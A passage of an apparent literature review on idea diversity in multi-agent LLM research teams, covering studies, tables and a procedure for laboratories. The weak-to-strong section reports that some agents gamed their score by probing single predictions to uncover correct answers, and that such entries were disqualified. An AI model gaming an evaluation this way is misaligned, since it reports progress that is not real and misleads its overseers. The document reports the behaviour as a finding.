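The most direct test is *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten set-ups using GPT-4o-mini on the same seven topics as Si and colleagues. Each set-up produced 700 ideas, and in most set-ups the model proposed, criticised and revised its ideas. The researchers removed duplicates using a similarity threshold of 0.8. GPT-4 then compared the remaining proposals in pairs with those from a single round of self-criticism, so 50% in the last column means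 equal quality.

| Set-up | Ideas left after removing duplicates | Share of the ten best-ranked proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% | not compared |
| One round of self-criticism | 77% | baseline |
| Three critics in parallel | 80% | 41% |
| Three rounds of criticism | 85% | 52% |
| Four rounds of criticism | 86% | 48% |
| Specialist persona for the critic | 76% | 55% |
| Specialist persona for the proposer | 81% | 45% |

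Giving the proposer a specialist persona, such as "Physics-AI" or "Psychology-AI", made the ideas slightly more varied but somewhat worse. Giving one to the critic made them slightly less varied but somewhat better. With 700 ideas per set-up, differences of three or four points could be due to chance, so the evidence for personas and parallel critics is weak. The gain from repeated criticism is much larger.

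Even that gain may come from the detail that revision adds to proposals. Two proposals with different details have less similar embeddings, even if they use the same method. No human rated the ideas. The 69% can't be compared with Si and colleagues' 5%, because each set-up produced only 100 ideas per topic.

Different prompts did not fix the narrow range of ideas that both Chen and colleagues and Tang and Yang found. In Zhong and colleagues' study, separate topics made the proposals much more varied. Planned directions work in much the same way as separate topics and are probably the best first choice for a research team, but nobody has compared them directly with personas and lists on the same research question.

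*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to test quality as well as diversity. Its system searches for equations that fit data, using one pool of candidates with strict selection and another with loose selection. On ten physics problems, loosening selection in the strict pool raised the diversity score from 0.302 to 0.315 but lowered the best accuracy from 0.5 to 0.3.

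A laboratory can compare prompts itself without running any experiments. It could collect a hundred proposals with the plain prompt, a hundred with planned directions and a hundred with specialist personas, and have someone sort them into families without knowing which prompt produced which. If the largest family's share doesn't fall, changing the prompt has probably changed only the wording of the proposals, and the laboratory would need a stronger measure, such as rejecting proposals that reuse a known method.

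## Whether mixing different models adds coverage

Prompts and sampling settings change which of a model's ideas its copies propose, but every copy still has the same weights. A laboratory can instead give some branches to a different model, which has its own probability of proposing each idea family. By the coverage formula, this helps if the second model is more likely to propose families that the first rarely proposes, and it helps most if the first would never propose them.

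Companies collect different training text, hire different raters and reward different behaviour, so their models could well have different favourite answers. Post-training alone can change these. In Parikh's census, two DeepSeek models from the same pre-training run had different top answers in 40 of the 96 categories. Some models also consistently give unusual answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, while most models said cheddar and apple.

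Other factors make different models similar. They learn from much the same published literature, and their raters tend to reward familiar answers. Models also learn from each other's output. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cloud and colleagues in which a model picked up another model's tendencies from number sequences alone, although no single sequence revealed them.

### Twelve models reading the same papers

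Bisht and colleagues tested three models each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read a full paper and wrote one hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model did this ten times for each of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers. In a second task, the models read only a summary of a paper's experiments and tried to recover its original hypothesis. Because that task has one right answer, it shows how similar the embeddings are when the models should agree.

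| Average similarity between hypotheses | Same model | Different models, same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis, materials | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| New hypothesis, biology | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Original hypothesis, materials | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Original hypothesis, biology | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

For new hypotheses, most of the drop in similarity comes from switching to any other model, and switching to another company's model lowers it by only another 0.02. Ten hypotheses from one model had an average Vendi score (the effective number of distinct ideas) of 2.9 on materials papers, while ten from ten different models scored 3.6. On biology papers the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1, and it rose on every paper in both fields. If all pairs were equally similar, about 19 hypotheses from one model would score as high as ten from ten models, so mixing ten models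 adds roughly as much variety as doubling the number of copies. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials and 7.4 in biology.

Text length may affect these figures. Models that wrote longer hypotheses repeated themselves more, with a correlation of 0.74 on materials papers and 0.68 on biology papers. Length was only weakly related to a model's similarity to other models (0.32 and 0.27), and Bisht and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain the convergence between models. But if length inflates the similarity within a model, part of the small gain from mixing could be due to length rather than ideas.

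The prompt may also have made the models look more alike than they are, because it required them to start from a gap or open question in the paper, and many papers list only a few.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's census doesn't need embeddings because it can check directly whether two one-word answers match. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all the models' answers. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 14 categories with detailed human data, Parikh also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people.

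Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to choose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. When 44 of the models named an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Telling a second model to give a different answer may therefore lead it to the same second choice as the first model.

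The census also measures how unusual each model is, as the average number of bits of surprise in its answers given the other models' answers. One extra bit means the answers are half as likely. American frontier models averaged 1.54 bits and models from Chinese laboratories 1.59, so neither group stands out on this measure. The most unusual model was Phi-4, a small open model, at 5.30 bits, but only 15 of a sample of 22 answers unique to it were valid. Models with light post-training or a trained persona also ranked high, and few of them would be a laboratory's first choice for research.

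Model families do differ a little. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar rare answers came from the same family, compared with 43 expected by chance. Adding a model from another family should therefore give slightly more variety than adding one from the same family, which agrees with the small difference in Bisht and colleagues' table. A research proposal involves many more choices than a one-word answer, so the overlap between models' proposals could be much smaller.

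### Research runs with more than one model

Different models can find different solutions without improving the best result. In *AlphaLab*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments. They ran it separately with several models, giving each 50 experiments to design a small language model that trains in 20 minutes. They scored the results in bits per byte, where lower is better.

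Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.869 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.970. Their best designs differed in depth, width and training method. To measure how much scores varied by chance, Hogan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2's search five times and got scores from 0.964 to 1.020. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.2 was more than eight times the standard deviation of those five scores. More GPT-5.2 searches would probably have produced different designs but no better score.

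A fourth model, GPT-5.1-mini, got a unit conversion wrong and produced no valid result in 33 experiments. On the system's two other tasks, writing fast code for graphics chips and forecasting traffic, the models again found different solutions, and neither Opus nor GPT-5.2 led throughout. A laboratory may therefore need a trial run to learn which model is stronger on its problem.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, combined different models in one team, which Hogan and colleagues didn't do. For 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched together for a way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Both read the same leaderboard, and each proposed three to five configurations per round, which automatic sweeps expanded into more. The system generated 42,042 candidates, ran 10,469, and dropped the rest as near-duplicates or low priorities.

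The duplicate filter compared the discrete settings of two configurations, such as which pre-trained video model they used, and rejected a proposal if the overlap exceeded 90%. Two configurations that differ in one of the eight discrete settings share seven of their nine distinct values, an overlap of 78%, so both could run. The filter could therefore block near-copies but could not keep many experiments from using the same family of ideas, and 53% of all experiments used the same video model, V-JEPA 2.

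The two agents' choices also converged as both followed the leaderboard toward V-JEPA 2. On a scale from 0 to about 0.69, the difference between their choices fell from 0.48 when the second agent joined to about 0.13 later. Claude found the best configuration. 78% of the experiments have no reliable record of which agent proposed them, and Gemini proposed 43% of the rest. Li compared the team with random search and a standard optimiser but not with two copies of Claude, so the experiment can't show what mixing the models added.

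*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. Models wrote formal specifications for 581 programming problems, and the specifications were checked against test cases. Three runs of one model each solved 56% to 58% of the problems and together solved 439 (76%). One run each of three different models together solved 486 (84%). Three independent attempts at the single model's success rates would have solved about 92%. Mixing therefore recovered about half of what the single model lost to overlap, if the three models were about equally good. If one was stronger, less of the gain would come from variety.

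In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), eight research agents tried to reproduce published findings on 40 tasks. Claude Code had the best average score but won only 12 tasks, which suggests that the other agents could add coverage. But the agents tended to struggle on the same tasks, with a median correlation of 0.77 between their scores. Some of the other agents' 28 wins may also be luck, since the best of several noisy attempts usually beats any one agent's attempt.

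Mixing models can also make cooperation harder. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with teams of copies. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 points on average. But they usually did better on the basic tasks, and five finished within 0.8 points of the copies' total score. Weaker coordination matters less for separate branches than for agents that must work on the same program.

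### Whether different models make different mistakes

When models vote on which proposal to fund, it matters whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the larger one, the rates were 42% and 13%.

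More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the paper's regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. The strongest models, which a laboratory would most want to combine, may therefore be the least independent.

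Differences in what models write don't guarantee independent mistakes either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, beyond what chance would produce. They compared two ways of measuring how different the models were. One was embedding distance. The other used file compression:

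distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed size of one model's answer, and C(xy) is the size of both answers compressed together, which is smaller when they share patterns. If two answers compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together, their distance is 0.5. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled text to correct for how often each character appears.

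The pairs furthest apart in embedding distance gave the same wrong answers about as often as the closest pairs (a chance-corrected rate of 0.139 against 0.141). When distance was measured by compression instead, the rate fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the furthest. The rank correlation between compression distance and shared errors was modest, at −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and embedding distance, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. If a laboratory has records of the models' errors on past problems, it should compare those to choose a second voter.

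Voting can still benefit from mixing models. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixture beat the best single model on a logic test with four or more agents, by as much as 14 points with eight. Most of the gains elsewhere are smaller. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) chose teams of three from eleven open-weight models of similar size. Random teams averaged 71.9% on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and teams of the three most accurate models averaged 74.7%. Choosing models that were accurate and made different errors raised the average to 75.5%, with accuracy having by far the largest weight in the choice.

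The paper also proves when a less accurate team does better than a more accurate one in a simplified vote, where three models choose among four options. The vote fails only if all three favour the same wrong answer. The less accurate team therefore does better if its models err together rarely enough, or their wrong answers vary enough, to outweigh their lower accuracy.

### The cost of a weaker second model

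A weaker model hurts results most when another model merges all the answers into one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this design in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, using a benchmark of everyday instructions. Merging answers from six different models won 59.1% of comparisons with a reference model, while merging six answers from the strongest of them won 65.7%. Across more than 70 mixtures, a one-standard-deviation increase in average accuracy was associated with a performance gain 1.4 to 3.2 times as large as the same increase in variety, measured by the Vendi score.

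The effect of adding a second model depended on the gap in accuracy between the two. Li, Lin and colleagues merged 30 answers from one model, then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was equally accurate, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was five points weaker. A weaker model does less harm in a search with a reliable score, because a bad branch wastes its own computing but can't make the best result worse.

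A small calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile in a search. Suppose a laboratory runs ten branches in the lopsided field, where one family has a 60% probability, and 80% of the strong model's experiments work. Ten copies of that model then get a working result in 3.8 families on average. The table shows what happens if a second model runs five of the branches instead. Its probabilities are just as lopsided, but its most likely family may or may not be the same.

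| Share of the second model's experiments that work | Families with a working result, different favourite | Families with a working result, same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 3.1 |

If the second model has a different favourite from the first, it is worth including as long as at least about 44% of its experiments work. If the two share a favourite, the second model adds nothing at best. In AlphaLab, 38% of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, which is close to the middle row. The census and the hypothesis experiment both suggest that models often share a favourite, so a laboratory should check for this before it splits its budget. It can sort a hundred proposals from each model into families and see whether the largest family differs and whether any family appears only in the second set. The second model may also have a narrower range than the first,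 as GPT-5.4 did in Tang and Yang's comparison.

The laboratory can avoid much of the loss by having the second model write proposals and the strong model carry them out. Its results would then be closer to the top row, provided the proposals are sound. It could also start with an even split and shift work toward whichever model produces more improvements. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a system that searches for better programs, a fixed mixture of models did moderately better than GPT-5-nano alone, and a mixture that adjusted in this way did best. Part of the gain over GPT-5-nano alone may come from using stronger models.

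Planning directions is still the better first step. If every experiment worked, splitting ten branches evenly between the strong model and a model with a different favourite would cover 5.0 families in this field, compared with 4.4 for the strong model alone and 7.2 with planned directions. The two methods can also be combined with one more request, which asks a second model to add any directions missing from the plan.

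## Assigning directions and sharing records among running agents

A laboratory loses about a dollar when two copies of a model write the same proposal. It loses more when two agents run the same experiment, because the computing is also wasted, and agents that work for days can repeat each other many times. The laboratory can reduce this waste by choosing where each agent starts and what it sees of the others' work.

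### A team without coordination

The six agents, nearly all of which began by halving the batch size, were a comparison group for a larger system, AutoScientists. In the full system, Gao and colleagues add three agents called analysts, which propose experiments but don't run them. All nine agents read and write shared files that hold the best program so far, a log of every experiment, a forum and a list of directions that failed. The agents discuss what to pursue, split into teams, and reopen the discussion when a team stops finding improvements.

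Gao and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones matter. Every version began with the same program, which scored 0.998 bits per byte (lower is better).

| Version | Best score | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent agents | 0.9833 | 50 |
| Shared files, no discussion | 0.9814 | 50 |
| Teams and directions fixed in advance | 0.9833 | 71 |
| Teams that the agents formed, then fixed | 0.9806 | about 50 |
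| The full system's own teams and hypotheses, fixed | 0.9794 | about 50 |
| Full system | 0.9777 | 71 |
| One agent alone | 0.9790 | 50 |

The full system improved the program by 0.0203, about 38% more than the independent agents' 0.0147. Besides coordinating its agents, the full system had the three analysts and ran 21 more experiments, although it had reached its final score by about the 45th experiment. Gao and colleagues ran each reduced version only once, but the full system's three runs ended within 0.002 of one another, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.0056.

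One agent working alone also beat the six independent agents on the same number of experiments, because it could build each improvement on the last. The independent agents averaged about eight experiments each, and most spent one or two of them finding the same change. Running six agents at once saves time, but without a shared best program it loses most of the depth of a long search. After 50 experiments, the full system led the single agent by only 0.0013, within the spread of the full system's three runs. Its clearer advantage was speed. It reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65.

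The effect of isolating the agents varied between tasks. On a task about how cells communicate, the score fell from 0.924 with the full system to 0.435 with independent agents. On a drug-safety task, it fell from 0.867 to 0.853, which is less than the difference between repeated runs of the full system.

### Why a log of results doesn't prevent duplicates

In the version without discussion, teams shared files but still tested the same ranges of settings as each other, and the run needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a comparable run of the full system.

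In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) traced two such collisions through the logs of CORAL, a system in which agents choose their own experiments and share notes. Four agents running GPT-5.5 were rewriting libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language. One agent, A, had just raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42 out of 100, and another, B, began building on A's program. Both then chose to make the program reject duplicate attributes. A submitted first and scored 8.74. Two minutes later B submitted nearly identical code and got the same score. B had checked the log only at the start of its session, before A's result was in it.

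Both agents noticed the duplication and identified the same next step, a set of checks on reserved names. B posted a note claiming this work so that the others would avoid it, but A had last looked at the notes before then and built the checks too. This was the second feature the two agents had duplicated in 13 minutes. Both versions scored 9.79.

These collisions involved unfinished experiments, which don't appear in a log of finished ones. When one of nine agents picks its next experiment, the other eight may all be in the middle of theirs, and the longer an experiment takes, the longer it is missing from the log. An up-to-date log can make a collision more likely, because copies tend to draw the same conclusion from it and can't see what the others have started.

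CORAL also scored each submission against the program it started from, not against the team's best. It therefore recorded both of B's duplicates as improvements, so its records listed four improvements when there were only two.

Claims prevent duplicate work only if an agent must check for other claims when it starts. In AutoScientists, an agent has to claim an experiment from a queue before running it, and the system rejects any claim based on an out-of-date copy of the queue. Two agents therefore can't claim the same entry, but they could still run separate entries that describe the same method in different words.

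Old results are worth keeping even though they don't prevent collisions. In another CORAL run, one agent added a text-formatting feature that raised the score, but a program without the feature later took the lead. The best program lacked it for 33 attempts, until a second agent read the old note and rebuilt the feature, raising the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two more agents then added the same feature without improving the best score.

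*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a shared workspace that would show agents which areas others have explored and reward them for reproducing each other's results. This could turn some duplicates into planned replications, but the proposal has not been tested in experiments.

### Nine copies with and without directions

Anthropic tested assigned directions in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better.

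The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score on test questions, s is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and a is the strong model's score after training with the agents' method. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

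Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and could post findings to a forum, share code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. In one team, each agent's prompt suggested a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weights of the training examples. The other team's prompts had no such suggestions.

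The team with directions reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the team without directions reached almost triple the human result, which puts it a little below 0.69.

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families:

- self-training
- ensembles
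- distillation
- data filtering
- confidence weighting
- loss functions
- unsupervised elicitation
- curriculum
- model internals
- evolutionary methods
- other

They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working on at each point. The entropy of the team without directions soon collapsed as its agents concentrated on a few families, such as self-training. The team with directions stayed spread out.

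Each condition had only one team, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The confidence bands on the entropy curves come from resampling the agents within each team. Those agents read one another's findings, so the bands don't show how much a second team would differ. Scores also varied widely between methods, and five of the agents' methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. A team's best result can therefore depend on whether one agent finds an exceptional method, and a second team without directions might have found one.

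The directions contained advice from people who knew the field about which approaches were worth trying, and that advice may have helped in addition to the variety. Giving all nine agents the complete list would have separated the two effects, but the published comparison has only the two teams.

A PGR of 0.97 also overstates how useful the method would be elsewhere. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test questions guided their search. Some agents gamed the score, for example by changing the prediction for a single question and checking whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. On two new sets of questions, the best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training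 system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

### Comparing the designs

Vague directions worked better than specific ones. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to work on, and progress was much slower. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice, and agents committed to them were less free to change course after early bad results.

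Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed order (propose an idea, plan it, write the code, test it, train and analyse) than when they had no prescribed steps. An agent free to choose its own steps would first run a small experiment to check the assumption its idea depended on, and start full training only if the assumption held. Wen and colleagues saw these patterns across many development runs but did not confirm them at full scale.

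Directions can also fail if they are poor and nobody can change them. In Gao and colleagues' table, teams with directions fixed in advance scored 0.9833, the same as six agents with no coordination. Teams that started with the full system's own directions and kept them did better, at 0.9794. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the full system's ability to reorganise its teams, but one of the three full runs ended at 0.9795. The quality of the directions therefore probably mattered more than the freedom to change them, although a laboratory that doesn't yet know which directions are good needs that freedom.

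A list of dead ends keeps agents from repeating failed experiments but doesn't give them new ideas. Gao and colleagues took the best program from one run and gave it, with the same list of dead ends, to a single agent and to a nine-agent team. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments, mostly because it kept adjusting settings that were already well tuned. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments, the first from a change the single agent never proposed.

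A list of dead ends can also rule out a good direction because one agent implemented it badly. Zhang and colleagues' system records experiments that ran correctly but didn't help separately from those that crashed or gave wrong output. AutoScientists lets an agent return to a listed dead end if it explains what will be different this time.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, an adviser agent reads a summary of all the results and gives each worker a concrete experiment. Each worker sees only its assignment, its program and feedback on its last attempt. The adviser and the workers start a new session every time, so they don't carry a growing conversation from one experiment to the next.

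To test the assignments, Zhang and colleagues saved the state of a run at two points and continued from each point three times with assignments and three times without. On the XML task, the runs without assignments made 84% less progress from one point and 53% less from the other. On a task of speeding up a small numerical program, they made 11% and 46% less. In one run, the adviser had proposed three different features, but the researchers withheld its proposals from the workers. All three workers built the same feature, and none of them improved the score. The workers in the other two runs also duplicated each other's work.

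The adviser used less than 0.6% of the tokens and at most 2.3% of the model cost. Like a planner that writes directions, it can't assign a family it doesn't identify. The quality of its decisions could also limit large teams. With the full token budget, fifteen workers was not the best team size on any of the four software tasks, although each worker also got fewer attempts.

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about how much agents should see. Wen and colleagues got the best results by copying all findings into every agent's workspace, where it could browse them freely. Keyword search and a separate search service both did worse because agents found only what they already knew to look for. Zhang and colleagues gave every worker the full record and everyone else's current program. On the program-speed task, the program their system produced after a long run took 1,336 processor cycles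 instead of an average of 1,112, about 20% more. The likely reason for the difference is that the full record helped Wen's agents choose their own experiments but mostly distracted Zhang's workers, who only had to carry out assignments.

| Design | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A vague direction for each agent | All agents starting in the same family | Agents drifting together later |
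| List of dead ends | Repeats of failed experiments | Two agents starting the same new experiment |
| Claims before starting | Two agents running one experiment at the same time | The same method under two descriptions |
| An adviser that assigns tasks | Collisions between workers | Gaps in the adviser's own ideas |

### Whether discussion makes agents converge

Agents that coordinate by discussion may converge on the same idea. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested this on more than 10,000 research proposals. Small groups of agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3 with different personas, debated a topic and then turned the debate into one proposal. Each set-up ran 50 separate debates on each of 20 topics.

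Groups of early-career researchers with no leader produced the most varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied, with 4.65. A model that judged quality scored the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 versus 7.88 on a ten-point scale. As the number of agents rose from three to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

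Debates began with the most varied ideas when each agent wrote down its own before reading anyone else's. When the agents split into subgroups, variety recovered midway through the debate and they kept criticising one another for longer. These effects depended on the model. Subgroups reduced variety with o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

This evidence applies only partly to a team that runs experiments. The scores compare the final proposals of separate debates, while a laboratory needs variety among the branches of one team. Within a single debate, the ideas became more spread out over the rounds, although the group settled on a general direction. The agents also ran no experiments, so no result could overturn a consensus. Seniority alone doesn't explain the ranking, since senior personas gave more varied proposals than junior ones when all the agents debated as equals.

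In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the team did worse on all four tasks without discussion. On one task, predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood, the correlation between predicted and true values fell from 0.873 to 0.714. The agents used discussion to drop weak proposals and divide the work, and each team left with its own direction, whereas the DeepSeek groups had to agree on a single proposal. Discussion is therefore less likely to narrow a search when it ends in a division of labour than when it ends in a consensus.

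A much larger group of agents also produced little that was new. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, worked for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories. People set up the hardware, budgets and topics. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Torres's *No. 036* (2026) reports that raters who did not know which were which scored the agents' studies higher than human-written preprints for rigour but lower for novelty and significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents also introduced far fewer new concepts.

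Discussion may have had little to do with the narrow range of ideas. The agents sent an average of about ten messages each over twelve weeks, and comparing agents with people can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of using similar models. Copies that never communicate also propose a narrow range of ideas. Open exchange clearly helped with checking, since 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

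### A procedure for running a team

The tests above are small, and most compare single runs, so a laboratory should treat these steps as a starting point and check them on its own problem.

1. **Choose the team size with a short trial.** Use no more agents than the computing can keep busy. In Gao and colleagues' tests, fourteen agents never gave the best result on any of three tasks, and on one protein task two agents scored 0.874 and fourteen scored 0.506. Repeated proposals, rediscovered dead ends and an empty queue of experiments are signs that the team is too large.

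2. **Write one vague direction per agent.** A planning request like the one for the school-mathematics proposals can produce them. Each direction should leave the experiment and the order of work to the agent.

3. **Collect first ideas before sharing anything.** Each agent writes its first proposal without seeing the others', and a person or a separate copy then compares the proposals by method. If two agents have the same method, one of them gets a new direction before any experiment runs.

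4. **Require a claim before every experiment.** The agent writes a one-sentence description of the method, and the system checks it against all current claims at that moment. The check should compare methods, since two agents may describe the same one differently. A claim should expire after about twice the expected length of the experiment, so that a crashed agent doesn't block a direction.

5. **Log failures with their causes.** Separate ideas that ran correctly and didn't help from ideas that crashed or that nobody tested properly. Give the full log to the agents that choose experiments. An agent may retry a dead end if it states what has changed.

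6. **Compare every result with the team's best program.** This exposes duplicates that look like progress. Rerun any improvement smaller than twice the normal variation between runs. Let a new direction develop for several experiments before judging it against one that agents have already tuned.

7. **Check the spread of ideas regularly.** Count how many agents are working in the largest family. If more than half are in one family and it has stopped producing gains, move some of them to directions nobody is pursuing. Ten experiments without an improvement is a reasonable point to reassign an agent.

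8. **Add an adviser if collisions continue.** The adviser should see the results from every direction and give each worker a different task. A person should read its assignments from time to time and add a direction that it has never proposed.

9. **Run each design more than once.** Two or three small teams with directions and the same number without will show how much results vary by chance. One large team of each kind will not.

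## Whether more varied ideas lead to better results

Directions, personas and filters can spread a team's ideas over more families, but the evidence from studies that measured both variety and results is mixed on whether variety improves results. In machine-learning competitions, agents did worse when their prompts asked for similar ideas. In a large Anthropic study on correcting bad behaviour in models, teams settled on one method and kept improving, and different starting ideas didn't help them.

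### Machine-learning competitions

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, a study led by Meta. MLE-bench has 75 tasks from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle, and a run wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. They tested six models in two agent programs, with 10 to 20 runs per task.

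Each run began with up to five draft ideas. The researchers noted which type of machine-learning model each draft proposed to train, such as decision trees or an image network, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the types. Agents whose drafts had higher entropy won more medals.

The correlation is weak evidence that variety causes success, because the stronger models also had more varied ideas. The three stronger ones, OpenAI's o3 and two gpt-oss models, used an average of 3.5 types in their first five ideas, while the three weaker models used 2.8. A stronger model may know more methods and also write better code.

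Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek-R1 in two agent programs and ten runs per task. The ordinary prompts showed the agent its earlier drafts, asked for something different, and requested a simple idea first and more complex ones later. The altered prompts dropped these requests and asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts. With the altered prompts, the share of tasks on which an agent used at most two types rose from 40% to 70%, and the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one program and 8.4 points in the other.

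The experiment shows that reducing variety harms results, but it does not show that adding more improves them, because the ordinary agents already had prompts that encouraged variety and no group had stronger ones. In a separate test without those prompts, changing the temperature made no difference to the medal rate, but higher temperatures improved the agents' ranking in head-to-head comparisons.

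About half of the lost medals came from two tasks on converting written text, such as dates and numbers, into its spoken form. Agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but their other drafts worked. Varied ideas helped here because the agent had alternatives when it couldn't implement one. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as models get better at programming. Some of the loss may also come from no longer asking for a simple first idea, since simple programs are easiest to finish.

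### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), suggests the opposite. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, which are kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using a shared survey of published methods that four other agents had written beforehand. Each copy repeatedly read the survey and a leaderboard, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and posted the result to a forum. It started a fresh session for each method and kept notes in a file.

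A method's score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes, combined over three to five tests. Teams tried 44 to 221 methods per failure. Their best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

For each failure, one method dominated. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. But on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once the latter scored better.

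The researchers measured variety as the entropy of the method families in a moving window, divided by its maximum. Averaged over the ten failures, variety stayed near 0.5 and fell slightly while the scores rose. They conclude that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with performance, but ten teams on ten problems of different difficulty are not enough evidence to establish that. Three teams kept exploring to the end and closed 40%, 57% and 96% of their gaps. The other seven, most of which narrowed to a single mechanism, closed between 26% and 82%.

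The average team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. The study's appendix presents this as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But a search that drew methods at random, with the same variety throughout, would produce much the same curve. By the best-of-n formula, the best of 160 draws averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the first 40 averages 2.16, or 81% as far.

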